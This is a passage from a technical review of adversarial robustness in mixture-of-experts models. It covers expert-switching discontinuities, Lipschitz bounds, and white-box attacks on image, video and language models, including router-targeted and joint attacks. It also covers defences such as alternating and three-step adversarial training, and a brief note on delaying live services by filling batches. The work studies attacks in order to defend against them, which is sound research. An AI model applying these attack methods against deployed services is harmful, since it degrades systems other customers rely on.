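| Delay | Experts sit on several processors | vLLM and SGLang support this, and DeepSeek does it | The layout of closed services |
| Delay | Load balancing can't keep up with each batch | vLLM's balancer is optional and makes no copies of experts by default | Which operators balance every batch |
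| Delay | The attacker sends enough traffic | Filling half a batch delayed all 13 models tested | The effect of smaller shares, and of any share on other customers of a live service |

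## What happens when a small change to the input switches the expert?

By making a small change to an input, such as a photo to be classified, an attacker can switch which expert processes it. The attacker alters nothing but the input, and the damage depends on how much the two experts' outputs for it differ. In the main tests on image classifiers, attacks often switched experts, but the sparse models made fewer mistakes than dense models that used a roughly similar amount of computation.

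### Why the output can jump

Suppose that in a layer with k = 2, expert 1 scores 2.0 for a token with representation z, and experts 2 and 3 are almost tied at 1.0. If expert 2 is slightly ahead, the layer outputs 0.73·e₁(z) + 0.27·e₂(z), and e₃(z) replaces e₂(z) if expert 3 moves ahead. The output then jumps by 0.27 times the difference between e₂(z) and e₃(z), no matter how small the change that reversed their order.

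With k = 1 and a gate weight of 1, the output jumps by the full difference between the two experts' outputs. A larger k makes the jump smaller. The k gate weights add up to one and the expert at the cutoff has the lowest, so its weight is at most 1/k. The jump is therefore at most half the difference in Mixtral, where k = 2, and an eighth in a model with k = 8.

Someone with white-box access can easily calculate the distance to the nearest switch. Each expert has a router vector, which is its column in the router's matrix. The length of the shortest change in z that closes the gap between two experts' scores is the gap divided by the distance between their router vectors. If the gap is 0.5 and the vectors are 4 apart, a change of length 0.125 is enough.

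*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of the input space lies near such a switch. The boundaries where the expert switches have no volume, just as a line has no area, but the strips around them do. Most of that volume is near ties between two experts, and the share near ties among three or more shrinks toward zero as the strips get narrower.

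They also modelled z as drifting at random. The chance that it has crossed a boundary by time t is at least

2(1 − Φ(r/√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the distance to the nearest boundary, scaled by the strength of the noise. When √t equals r, the chance is at least 32%, and when √t is twice r, it is at least 62%. An attacker can do better than random drift by heading straight for the boundary. Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not describe deliberate attacks.

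A test on a four-layer image model with 32 experts and k = 4 confirmed the jump. As the change to the layer's input shrank towards zero, the difference in output stayed about the same size. That input was chosen because its jump was large, so the test doesn't measure how common large jumps are.

### What determines the damage

The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant. For a function f, it is the smallest number L such that

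‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. A small L means that a small change to the input can only cause a small change to the output. A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the output changes by 2 between inputs 0.01 apart, L must be at least 200, and if the inputs are 0.0001 apart, it must be at least 20,000.

Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, therefore analysed a "smooth" mixture, in which every expert runs and the softmax weights p_i(x) multiply their outputs f_i(x). Their Lemma 1 bounds its Lipschitz constant:

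L_f ≤ max L_i + sup ‖Σ p_i(x) · f_i(x) · (s_i − s̄(x))‖.

Here L_i is the Lipschitz constant of expert i, s_i is its router vector, and s̄(x) is the average of the router vectors weighted by p_i(x). The maximum is over experts, and sup means the largest value over all inputs.

The proof applies the product rule. The output changes with x partly because each expert's output changes, and a weighted average of the experts' sensitivities can't exceed the largest one. The output also changes because the weights shift, and the gradient of a softmax weight is p_i(x)·(s_i − s̄(x)), which gives the second term.

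With two experts, let p be the weight on expert 1. Then s₁ − s̄ = (1 − p)(s₁ − s₂) and s₂ − s̄ = −p(s₁ − s₂), so the router term becomes

p(1 − p) · |f₁ − f₂| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖.

When the two experts have equal weights, p(1 − p) is ¼, so the router term is one quarter of the difference between their outputs times the distance between their router vectors. The table uses a distance of 4.

| Weight on expert 1 | Router term, outputs 1 and −1 | Router term, outputs 1 and 0.9 |
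|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

When the router weights the experts equally, experts that disagree contribute 2 to the term and experts that nearly agree contribute 0.1, even with the same router. The term almost disappears when the router strongly prefers one expert, because a small change to the input then barely affects the weights.

The smooth mixture gets closer to the networks people actually run as the router vectors grow. If the vectors become 100 times longer, the distance between them is 400 and the router term for the disagreeing experts is 200. Moving the weight on expert 1 from 10% to 90% then takes an input change of about 0.011 instead of 1.1. Switching experts still changes the output by at most 2, or 0.1 for the experts that nearly agree. In a top-1 network, the router distance therefore affects how easily an attacker can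 cause a switch, and the disagreement between the experts determines how much damage the switch does.

Some bounds ignore whether the experts agree. For example, one in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) adds up the router's sensitivity for each expert separately, so it stays large even when they all agree.

### When experts make a model less sensitive than a dense one

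Bubeck and Sellke had proved that a model that memorises its training data can't have a Lipschitz constant below a certain level, and that this minimum falls as the model gets more parameters. Puigcerver and colleagues were interested in the number of parameters because a sparse mixture can add them with little extra computation, which might make it more robust.

One comparison of the experts' own sensitivity with that of a dense model makes strong simplifying assumptions. The experts are linear, each fits its share of the data by least squares, and the assignment of data to experts is fixed in advance. A linear model takes the dot product of the input and a weight vector w, and its Lipschitz constant is the length of w.

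Suppose the data for two experts lie in perpendicular directions, and the experts learn the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3). A dense model trained on all the data has to learn both, so its weights are (3, 3), which have length 4.24. Each expert's weights have length 3, which is 1/√2 times the dense model's. With E experts of equal size and fully separated data, the factor is 1/√E, or about 0.18 for 32 experts. Bubeck and Sellke's minimum falls by the same factor when a model has E times as many parameters.

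The guarantee weakens as the groups of data overlap, and it can reverse. Suppose expert 1 is trained on the input 1 and expert 2 on the input −1, both with target 1. The experts learn the weights 1 and −1, so each has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best single weight for both points is 0, so the dense model's Lipschitz constant is 0. However, this lower constant is no use, because the dense model ignores its input and predicts 0 for both points, while the experts predict both targets correctly.

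The two parts of the bound are in some tension. Experts tend to have low sensitivity individually when they handle different kinds of data, but switching between them is harmless only if they agree. A mixture can have both low sensitivity and harmless switching if its experts specialise on most inputs and agree near the boundaries where the router switches. In the example above, both experts output 0 at the input 0, so a router that switches there causes no jump.

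The fixed assignment also leaves out an attacker's attempt to send an input to the wrong expert. In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) analysed linear experts on separated data with random noise in the inputs. For two equally common experts with one feature each, a true weight of 1, and a signal variance eight times the noise variance, their formulas give an expected error of 0.89 times the noise variance for the experts with correct routing and 1.60 times for the dense model, which picks up noise from the irrelevant feature. But if the disturbance makes the router choose the wrong expert, they find that the dense model can do better, because one specialised expert is a poor substitute for another.

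### Attacks on an image classifier

Puigcerver and colleagues compared V-MoE, a vision transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, with two dense vision transformers. V-MoE has 32 experts in every second feed-forward layer and sends each token to 2 of them. All three models were trained on JFT-300M, a proprietary image collection, and then on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos.

| Model | Total parameters | Computation per image (billion operations) | Error on unaltered ImageNet images |
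|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dense model (ViT-B/32) | 102 million | 8.9 | 19.3% |
| V-MoE-B/32 | 981 million | 12.4 | 17.8% |
| Larger dense model (ViT-B++/32) | 194 million | 17.9 | 17.2% |

The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which requires white-box access. PGD calculates how each pixel affects the model's loss, moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the loss, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than a fixed limit back within it. The attack repeated this 40 times. A second attack, AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size during the attack, ran for 100 steps.

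V-MoE had a lower error than the smaller dense model over a wide range of perturbation limits, and roughly matched the larger dense model. AutoPGD was a slightly stronger attack than PGD, but the models ranked the same under both. At a limit of 0.001 on JFT-300M, for example, the smaller dense model's top prediction was wrong for 74.4% of images under PGD and 75.7% under AutoPGD, compared with 60.7% without an attack. V-MoE also kept its lead when the team trained both models on attacked images.

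Puigcerver and colleagues describe this as a comparison at equal computation, but V-MoE used 39% more computation than the smaller dense model, and the larger dense model used 44% more than V-MoE. A dense model that used as much computation as V-MoE would presumably fall between the two, so V-MoE probably still has an advantage at equal computation, but a smaller one than it has over the smaller dense model.

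The results also only partly support the theory about parameters. The team varied the number of experts from 2 to 32 while keeping k = 2. On JFT-300M, robustness improved up to 16 experts. On ImageNet, every model with more than two experts did about equally well under attack. If sensitivity had scaled with 1/√E, going from 4 to 32 experts would have cut it by a factor of 2.8. This mismatch is not very surprising, because real images and non-linear experts differ greatly from what the theory assumes.

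In another test, the attacker tried to cause uneven load as well as a wrong prediction, hoping that overfull experts would drop tokens. This gave no significant advantage. The test used only one weighting between the two goals, the same as in training, so an attack that put more weight on the load might do better.

### Are the experts near a boundary interchangeable?

The attacks changed the routing a great deal. For each token, Puigcerver and colleagues divided the number of experts selected both before and after the attack by the number selected at either time. They defined the rate of routing changes as one minus the average of this ratio. In layer 1, the rate reached nearly 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD.

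When each token uses two experts and one is replaced, the old and new pairs share one expert out of three, which counts as a change of 0.67. If no token swapped both experts, a rate of 0.5 would mean that about three quarters of the tokens had swapped one.

Since V-MoE still beat the smaller dense model, they proposed the redundancy hypothesis, which holds that experts near a router boundary produce similar outputs, so switching between them does little harm. They argue that the experts can't be interchangeable everywhere, because V-MoE would then be no more accurate than a dense model. The effect of adding experts is better evidence that they aren't fully interchangeable. V-MoE's error on unaltered images fell from 18.9% with two experts, when every token uses both, to 17.8% with 32.

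The similarity plausibly arises because V-MoE adds random noise to the router's scores during training. A token near a boundary would sometimes go to one expert and sometimes to the other, so both would learn to handle it. Puigcerver and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A model from an untrusted source may lack the similarity, because an attacker can make its experts different on purpose.

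They also didn't compare the experts' outputs directly. The result could also be explained by other facts: the lost expert usually had the lower gate weight, the other expert often stayed, and the residual connection stayed in place. The hypothesis would be doubtful if tied experts gave very different outputs, or if swapping them on an unaltered image often changed the predicted label.

V-MoE's apparent robustness may partly reflect a weakness of PGD, which is not well suited to finding harmful expert switches. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of the loss is zero for the scores of unselected experts, because those experts never ran. PGD uses gradients of the same kind, so it has no information about what lies across a routing boundary and crosses it more or less by accident. Attacks that target the router and the experts separately are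 a better test. An attack that deliberately looked for harmful switches and did much more damage than PGD would be evidence against V-MoE's robustness.

### Switched experts in language models

Later work on language models suggests that most switches are harmless but some are not. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to generate answers to 2,048 maths problems with SGLang, then ran the same text through the training software Megatron. The two programs round numbers differently, and this difference served as a natural experiment.

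When SGLang and Megatron ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of their routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one of the model's 48 layers. Ma and colleagues measured how far the predicted probabilities differed using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. When they forced Megatron to use the experts SGLang had chosen, the divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 0.00075. Switched experts therefore explain most of the difference in divergence between the two models.

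All these numbers are small, which fits the redundancy hypothesis. But a minority of tokens changed much more than the average. Tokens whose probability more than doubled or halved were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one, and holding the routing fixed removed most of that excess. Rounding is a much weaker disturbance than an attack, so an attacker should be able to cause more of these large changes.

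Yoon and colleagues swapped experts directly. For each token in a correct solution to a maths problem, they replaced the router's choice of experts in one layer with 32 other sets of the same size, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. For each set, they measured the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They then grouped the tokens by the average of this probability across the alternative sets. The figures are for the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

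| Average probability under alternative sets | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best set tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For more than three quarters of tokens, the model still gave the right next token an average probability above 90% when it used other experts. This shows considerable redundancy among the experts, especially since a replacement set could differ from the original in several experts at once. For the most uncertain 7% of tokens, the best set of experts raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. The same gain was 11.8 points in gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 in OLMoE and 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

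These gains are an imperfect guide to what an attacker could do. Yoon and colleagues compared the router's choice with the best of the expert sets they tested, while an attacker would want the worst. They also chose the experts directly, but an attacker would have to find an input that makes the router choose them. Still, the uncertain tokens are the obvious target, because the model is already close to giving a different answer.

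### Removing the jump

A developer can make the layer continuous by bringing experts in gradually. Tran Huu and colleagues also used experts that scored just below the cutoff, with a weight that fell to zero as the score dropped. They set the range of scores that qualified so that each token used half an extra expert on average. In the four-layer image model, this removed the jump.

They also trained language models with 16 experts and k = 2 and measured their perplexity on ordinary text and an attacked version of it.

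| Model | Ordinary text | Attacked text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top-k | 35.5 | 44.2 | 24% |
| Smoothed | 34.4 | 42.9 | 25% |

The smoothed model was better on both, but the attack raised perplexity by about the same proportion, so smoothing did not make the model noticeably more resistant to this attack. That would be expected if the jumps were not causing most of the harm. An attack aimed at the router might give a different result.

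Evidence for other changes to the router is mixed. Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers*, trained the router of a small V-MoE to keep its choices steady when the input changes. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images rose from 75.8% to 76.3% with k = 2 and from 75.2% to 75.9% with k = 1, so steadier routing at least didn't reduce accuracy.

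How tokens and experts are matched may matter more. *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) compares several routing methods on five image datasets under PGD and two other attacks. Token-choice routing did poorly against all three attacks. The best method on average, USMoE, scored 46.2% under PGD. Robustness found with one routing method may therefore not carry over to another. This is consistent with the earlier V-MoE result, which compared a mixture of experts with dense models.

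## Which is easier to attack, the router or the experts, and does adversarial training help?

In an image classifier without defences, the experts are easier to attack than the router. After adversarial training, the router can become the weaker part, at least against an attack designed to target it. Adversarial training does help, but the ordinary version often leaves a mixture of experts less robust than a dense network that does the same amount of computation. Versions that train the router and the experts in separate steps do better. The evidence comes from image and video classifiers, mostly small ones, and almost all of it involves white-box attacks. None of the studies below tested attacks on a language model.

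### Training a network on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network while it learns. For each batch of training images, the developer runs a short attack, such as a few steps of PGD, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y),

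where x is an image, y its correct label, ℓ the loss, and δ a change that may not exceed a limit ε in any pixel. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum and the developer's is the outer minimum. The studies below mostly use ε = 8/255, which lets an attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

A popular variant, TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty when the prediction for the altered image drifts away from it:

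ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + (1/λ) · max KL(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ)).

KL is the divergence from the previous section, and a smaller λ puts more weight on robustness. Both versions take a lot of compute because every attack step needs its own pass through the network. They also lower accuracy on ordinary images, from 92.1% to 79.1% in one test described below.

In a mixture of experts, an altered image can affect both the router and the experts. The router may send it to the wrong expert, or the right expert may produce the wrong output.

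### Robust routers with ordinary experts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much the router contributes on its own. They started from ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Each sparse layer had two experts, each using half of the layer's channels (its parallel feature detectors), and a router that picked one expert for each image. For comparison, they built a dense network with half the channels in every layer, about the size of the path that one image takes through the mixture.

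They then trained only the routers adversarially and left the experts with weights from ordinary training. Under a 50-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 37.64%, compared with 0% for the undefended mixture and 47.68% for the small dense network after adversarial training. Robust routing therefore helps even when no expert was trained on attacked images. This is consistent with earlier work that made networks more robust only by choosing which connections to keep, a method that reached 20.04% in the same test.

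Chen and colleagues also checked 10,000 test images to see whether the attack had changed the choice of expert in any layer. For 76.27% of the images, it had not. They report that percentage, the overall robust accuracy and the value in the top-left cell below. The other cells are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Prediction still right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same expert in every layer | 31.7% | 44.5% |
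| Different expert in at least one layer | 5.9% | 17.8% |

More than half of the attacks that left the routing intact still fooled the network (44.5 out of 76.3), compared with about three quarters of those that changed it. If the attack had never changed the routing, and the images that were rerouted had fared as well as the others, robust accuracy would have been about 42%, still below that of the small dense network.

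### Why training the experts weakened the routers

Adversarially training the experts as well, starting from the network with robust routers, raised overall robust accuracy, but attacks then changed the routing more often. This is probably because a router deep in the network takes its input from earlier layers. Training the experts in those layers changes that input and the directions in which an attack can push it, so the router's earlier training no longer fits the input it receives.

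Training everything at once did not solve the problem. The mixture reached 45.6% this way, below the small dense network's 48.1%, although the mixture has more parameters. With ordinary adversarial training, the mixture did worse than the small dense network in all 12 combinations of network and dataset that Chen and colleagues tried.

Their alternative, AdvMoE, treats the routers' training as a problem nested inside the experts' training:

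min over ψ of ℓ(ψ, φ*(ψ)), where φ*(ψ) minimises ℓ(ψ, φ) over φ.

Here ψ stands for the expert weights, φ for the router weights and ℓ for the TRADES loss. The aim is to find experts that are robust together with routers that have adapted to them. Solving the inner problem fully at every step would take far too long, so AdvMoE alternates:

1. Take a batch of images, attack the current network, and update the routers while the experts stay fixed.
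2. Take a different batch, attack the network again, and update the experts while the routers stay fixed.

Chen and colleagues have no proof that this training method converges, though it settled within 100 passes through the training data. It takes about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a stronger standard test that combines several attacks, including one that needs no gradients.

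| Network and training | Computation per image (billion operations) | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense, adversarial training | 0.14 | 80.2% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 0.15 | 78.8% | 45.6% | 40.4% |
| Mixture, alternating training | 0.15 | 80.2% | 51.8% | 45.1% |
| Full dense, adversarial training | 0.54 | 83.0% | 50.1% | 44.7% |

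Chen and colleagues describe the gain over the full dense network as 1 to 4 percentage points. That fits nine of the 12 combinations, which gained 0.8 to 4.0 points, but in the other three the mixture was worse by 1.2 to 4.6 points. Under AutoAttack, which they ran on four combinations, the gain shrank to between 0.1 and 0.8 points. It is fairer to say that alternating training roughly matches a dense network with less than half the computation.

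The gain over ordinary adversarial training of the same mixture is much clearer, at 4.7 to 7.0 points under AutoAttack, so the alternation matters.

Alternating training beat the dense network when each layer had fewer than eight experts and each expert kept at least half of the channels. It did worse with ten experts, and Chen and colleagues think the greater variety of paths makes the routers harder to train.

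### When each expert is a complete network

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, the 2025 dual-model study, came to a different conclusion about the router. Its main network has four experts, each a complete ResNet-18, and its router is a single fully connected layer. The router picks one expert per image, so an attacker has only one routing decision to change.

Write the output as F(x) = Σ a_i(x) · f_i(x), where a_i is the router's weight for expert i and f_i is that expert's prediction. To attack the router, the researchers searched for a change δ that alters

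Σ a_i(x + δ) · f_i(x),

as if the experts still saw the original image. To attack the experts, they used Σ a_i(x) · f_i(x + δ) instead. In both cases they then ran the altered image through the whole network. "Router attack" therefore describes what the attacker aimed at, and the experts see the altered image as well.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD.

| Training | Ordinary images | Attack on the whole network | Attack on the experts | Attack on the router |
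|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.1% | 53.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial, with a penalty on the second-ranked expert | 77.8% | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

In the undefended network, accuracy stayed above 50% when the attack targeted the router but fell to 3.1% when it targeted the experts. AutoAttack gave nearly the same results. The researchers conclude that the experts are more vulnerable because they are much more complex than the router.

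That conclusion is reasonable for an undefended network, but the first row shows a problem with the measurements. An attack on the whole network can use any change that an attack on the experts can find, so it should do at least as much damage. Yet it left accuracy at 52.5%, while the attack on the experts left it at 3.1%. The whole-network attack was poor at finding harmful changes, and the router figure may be too high for the same reason. The researchers recommend judging a network by the lowest of the three figures, which is about 3% for the undefended one.

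With small vision transformers as experts and TinyImageNet, a harder set of photos, the adversarially trained mixture classified 70.8% of ordinary images correctly, but 83.8% of the images altered to mislead the router. Because the attack raised accuracy, we can't use this result to judge how weak the router is.

### Training the runner-up expert

Standard adversarial training was also unstable in this design. Between the 80th and 90th pass through the data, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on ordinary images and more than 10 on attacked ones. The researchers traced the drop to the router switching to a different expert for attacked images. Training had focused on the network's overall output, which left some experts vulnerable.

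Their remedy, called RT-ER, adds a term to the loss:

ℓ(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x)),

where f₂ is the expert with the second-highest router weight on the attacked image. That is the expert most likely to take over if the attack changes the routing. The penalty pushes its predictions on attacked and ordinary images closer together, much like the expert redundancy that may protect V-MoE.

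RT-ER raised accuracy under the whole-network attack from 53.7% to 69.1%. Under AutoAttack it scored 54.4%, while AdvMoE scored 44.2% and TRADES 38.9% on the same architecture. The methods ranked in the same order under both attacks, but RT-ER's 15-point drop suggests that PGD overstates its robustness.

Accuracy under the router attack fell from 78.9% to 72.3% with RT-ER. This resembles the result from Chen and colleagues, in which the experts became more robust and the router less so, though the doubts about the router figures apply here too.

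Raising the penalty weight β from 1 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.7% to 77.8% and raised robust accuracy from 64.1% to 69.1%. At β = 9 the penalty overwhelmed the rest of the loss, and the network did no better than guessing among the ten classes.

### Combining a standard and a robust mixture

The dual-model itself tries to recover the lost ordinary accuracy. It averages the outputs of a standard mixture F_S and a robust mixture F_R:

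F_D(x) = (1 − α) · F_S(x) + α · F_R(x).

With α = 0.7, the robust mixture supplies 70% of the output. The researchers first trained the robust and standard mixtures separately, then jointly, alternating between RT-ER on the robust mixture and ordinary training of the combination. Joint training gave 92.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, as good as the standard mixture alone.

Under AutoAttack, the jointly trained pair kept 54.6% accuracy when the attack targeted the combination, but only 45.6% when it targeted the standard mixture. An attacker would target the standard mixture, so 45.6% is the number to compare with the 54.4% that the robust mixture keeps alone. On TinyImageNet, attacking the standard mixture left the pair with 28.8% accuracy. Running two mixtures on every image also doubles the computation.

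The study derives a guaranteed radius, meaning that any smaller change to the input can't flip the prediction. The proof assumes that the router's weights vary smoothly with the input. The tested networks use a router that selects a single expert and switches abruptly, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### A sparse layer near the end of the network

Ordinary adversarial training can be enough when a network makes few routing decisions and each expert is as large as the part it replaces. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced one or two late blocks of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with a sparse layer whose experts each had the full architecture of the original block. They trained on CIFAR-100 using 7-step PGD and tested with 20-step PGD and AutoPGD.

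The adversarially trained mixtures were more robust than the dense baseline, while normally trained mixtures gained little. One sparse layer gave more consistent results than two, and selecting two experts per image worked better than selecting one, though part of that advantage may come from the extra computation of running two full blocks.

This result is more consistent with the work of Chen and colleagues than it first appears. Their experts had half the channels of the dense network, so each image used a smaller model than the dense baseline. In the work of Pavlitska and colleagues, each image used a model at least as large as the baseline.

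They also tested models with 2 to 32 experts without the router, sending every image to one fixed expert and measuring the accuracy of each expert in turn. In three of the five models trained with the load-balancing loss of Fedus and colleagues, some fixed experts were more robust than the full mixture. In two of these, the best experts reached roughly 25% accuracy under PGD, up to 7.5 points above the dense baseline. On ordinary images, the learned router was usually better than a fixed expert.

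The weights were the same with and without the router, so in these models the routing itself reduced robustness. The size of the reduction is less certain, because picking the best of up to 32 experts by their test results exaggerates it.

Pavlitska and colleagues say the robust experts arose because balancing failed. The loss was supposed to spread images evenly across experts, but the router sent most of them to a few, which then received most of the adversarial training. A different balancing loss, based on the entropy of average expert use, kept more experts active and usually made the whole mixture more robust.

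### Routers in vision transformers

Ordinary adversarial training seems to work better for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. Puigcerver and colleagues found that V-MoE kept its lead over a dense model when they trained both on attacked images. In a single ImageNet test on DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, Chen and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 44.6% with ordinary adversarial training to 45.9% with their alternating method. Accuracy on unattacked images barely changed.

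Kada and colleagues worked on the router alone. Their penalty, Pairwise Router Consistency, discourages the router from sending the same image patch to different experts when the image is naturally distorted. Besides the ImageNet gains described in the previous section, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.2% to 82.1% with k = 1 and made sudden changes under input perturbations less frequent. These tests used natural distortions and random noise, not adversarial attacks. They are evidence that the penalty makes the router steadier, but the CIFAR-10 experiments showed that a robust network needs more than a steady router.

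Making a router stable is hard partly because of how it learns. *Teacher Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes gradient blocking, in which the router gets no useful feedback about experts it didn't select, especially early in training. Adversarial training would have the same problem, because an attacked image also runs through only the selected experts. *ReMoE* tries to improve robustness through the experts instead. Its layer is organised around regions of the image, because attacks often alter an image locally and ordinary transformers spread the damage across the whole image.

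### Attacking a video model's router

The best evidence that the router is the weaker part comes from video classification. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for UCF-101, a collection of clips showing 101 human actions. It has four experts, each a complete 3D ResNet-18, and a lightweight router network that selects one expert per clip. After ordinary adversarial training, it classified about 50% of unaltered clips correctly.

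Their router attack adds three things to PGD:

- The loss rewards changes that move the router's scores a long way relative to the size of the change in the clip. This ratio estimates the router's sensitivity near that clip, and the attack climbs towards the most sensitive direction.
- Each frame gets its own step size, which shrinks as the gradients for that frame accumulate, so that a few frames don't dominate the attack.
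- The attack steers the clip towards the expert that the router scored lowest, on the guess that this expert handles it worst.

The joint attack adds the router's loss to the whole network's loss, so a single change to the clip both misdirects the router and disrupts the prediction. The table gives the model's accuracy under each attack.

| Target | Attack | Limit 8/255 | Limit 14/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
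| Router | PGD | 42.2% | 39.3% |
| Router | Sensitivity, frame steps and lowest-scored expert | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| Experts | PGD | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Experts | Sensitivity and frame steps | 28.1% | 19.9% |
| Whole network | PGD | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Router and whole network together | Joint attack | 5.0% | 2.5% |

With plain PGD, the router looks more robust than the experts (42.2% against 32.0%). With the specialised attacks, it looks less robust (18.1% against 28.1%). The router attack left 23.5% when it did not steer inputs towards the lowest-scored expert, so the guess that these experts are weaker appears to be right, but most of the improvement over plain PGD came from the other changes.

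Wang and colleagues interpret the joint attack's 5.0% as a weakness in how the router and experts work together. It is also a sign that the earlier attacks were weak. The joint attack stays within the same pixel limit as PGD on the whole network, so a perfect whole-network attack would have done at least as much damage. A developer who tested only with PGD would have reported 22%, when the true figure is at most 5.0%.

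Attackers without the weights did much less damage. When Wang and colleagues computed the joint attack on one network and applied it to networks of a different type, accuracy stayed between 67% and 82%. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 49% on the networks they had computed the attack for.

### A defence in three steps

J-TLAT, the defence in the same study, has three steps in each round of training. It trains the router to keep its choice on attacked clips, then the two experts that the router scores highest on each attacked clip, and finally the whole network. The table compares J-TLAT with three alternatives at a limit of 8/255. "Whole-network training" uses Wang and colleagues' improved attack during training but omits the separate steps for the router and experts.

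| Model and training | Ordinary clips | PGD | AutoAttack | Router attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary adversarial training | 54.5% | 24.8% | 23.3% | n/a | n/a |
| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 49.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 18.2% | 6.2% |
| Mixture, whole-network training | 51.7% | 30.2% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 9.8% |
| Mixture, three-step training | 54.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 51.9% | 34.0% |

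Under the joint attack, the mixture-of-experts model had 34.0% accuracy after training in three separate steps, compared with 9.8% after whole-network training. It also used 62% less computation than the dense model.

The comparison with the dense model is harder to interpret because the dense model had only ordinary adversarial training. Part of the mixture's 11-point lead under AutoAttack could come from the better attack used to train the mixture.

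After three-step training, the router attack was almost harmless, with accuracy at 51.9% under both the smallest and largest limits. This could mean that the router is steady, or that the attack no longer finds useful directions in the retrained network. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a new attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different networks at different stages of defence, and they did not mean the same thing by an attack on the router.

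| Experiments | Experts | Routing decisions per image | How the researchers isolated the router | Weaker part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvMoE | 2 per layer, half the channels each | One per sparse layer | Attacked the whole network and checked whether the experts changed | Experts, when only the routers had robust training |
| Dual-model | 4 complete networks | One | Varied the router's weights while holding the experts' outputs fixed | Experts, before any defence |
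| Single sparse layer | Up to 32 versions of one block | One | Replaced the router with a fixed expert | Router, in three of five adversarially trained models |
| Video | 4 complete networks | One | Pushed the router's scores towards the lowest-scored expert | Router, after ordinary adversarial training |

Whether the model has been adversarially trained probably explains most of the disagreement. An image network with ordinary training fails under almost any competent attack, so an attacker doesn't need to target the router. In the dual-model study, adversarial training raised accuracy under the expert attack from 3.1% to 73.9%. After that, an attacker gains more by making the router send an image to an expert with less training on similar images.

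Attack strength depends heavily on whether gradients pass through the router's selection of experts. The gradients that PGD follows carry no information about experts that the router didn't select.

The dual-model researchers tested this by computing their attack on a smooth version of the network, in which all four experts run and the router's weights average their outputs, and then applying the altered images to the real network. Accuracy under the whole-network attack fell from 52.5% to 46.0% for the undefended mixture, from 53.7% to 51.0% after adversarial training, and from 69.1% to 69.0% for RT-ER. Blocked gradients therefore explain some of that attack's weakness but not most of it, since the expert attack had already cut accuracy to 3.1%. The figures for the router and expert attacks are identical to the earlier ones, so the researchers seem to have used the smooth version only for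 the whole-network attack.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the router's scores, which change smoothly even though the selection doesn't. Their transfer tests suggest that plain PGD worked poorly on one network. It left 94.8% accuracy on the model it was computed for, while single-step FGSM left 69.4%. Repeated steps should do at least as well as one, so PGD was probably following uninformative gradients.

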